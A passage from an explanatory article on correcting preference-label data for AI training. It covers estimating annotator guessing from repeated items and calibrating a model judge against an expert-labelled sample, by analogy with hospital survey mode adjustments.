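Repeated items can measure how much of an annotator's labelling is random. The half-committed annotators described earlier judge carefully 70% of the time and otherwise guess. If their careful judgments are stable, they give the same answer twice on 0.7² + (1 − 0.7²) / 2 = 74.5% of repeated pairs. A developer can calculate the 70% from that rate. If 71% of the labels favour a response, and guesses account for 15 percentage points of that, the share among careful judgments is (0.71 − 0.15) / 0.7, or 80%.

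This correction needs a record of who gave each label and enough repeats, spaced far enough apart that annotators don't remember their first answer. It only corrects for guessing. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass a consistency check, because their answers reflect a real preference about the wrong thing. An annotator who always picks the longer response will pass too. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest detecting different readings of a criterion by asking several questions about the same quality or by interviewing annotators about what they think the criterion means.

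### Calibrating against a trusted sample

The American hospital survey also corrects for how patients answer. Elliott and colleagues found that patients surveyed by telephone gave more positive answers than those surveyed by post, with some differences worth more than 30 percentile places in hospital rankings. The government measured such effects in an experiment that assigned patients to survey methods at random. For patients surveyed by telephone, the current correction takes 1.25 points out of 100 off the overall hospital rating, according to CMS's *Technical Notes for HCAHPS Star Ratings* (2026). (CMS is the agency that runs the survey.)

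A developer can calibrate a model judge in a similar way by having experts label a random sample of the pairs it judged. Suppose the judge picks the formatted answer in 62% of 10,000 pairs. In a random sample of 400 of those pairs, the judge picks the formatted answer 61% of the time and the experts pick it 54% of the time. Subtracting the seven-point difference from 62% gives a corrected estimate of 55%.

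If the judge and the experts disagree on a quarter of the 400 pairs, the 95% interval is about five points either way, from 50% to 60%. That may be precise enough for a published statistic, but after training with β at 0.1, a model would produce the formatted answer 50% of the time at the lower limit and 98% at the upper. Narrowing the interval to one point either way would take about 9,400 expert-labelled pairs, nearly as many as the judge labelled.

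Like Jain and colleagues' regression, calibration estimates an average without showing which individual labels are wrong. It also passes on any bias the experts have. If the experts also overrate bullet points, the corrected labels will still favour bullet points.

A trusted sample also goes out of date faster in training than in a survey. Hospitals can't do much to change how patients respond to a telephone call, so the results of one experiment can be used for years. But training changes the answers that the reward model has to score, and they may soon be unlike any that the experts saw. The developer then needs a new sample, drawn from the trained model's outputs.
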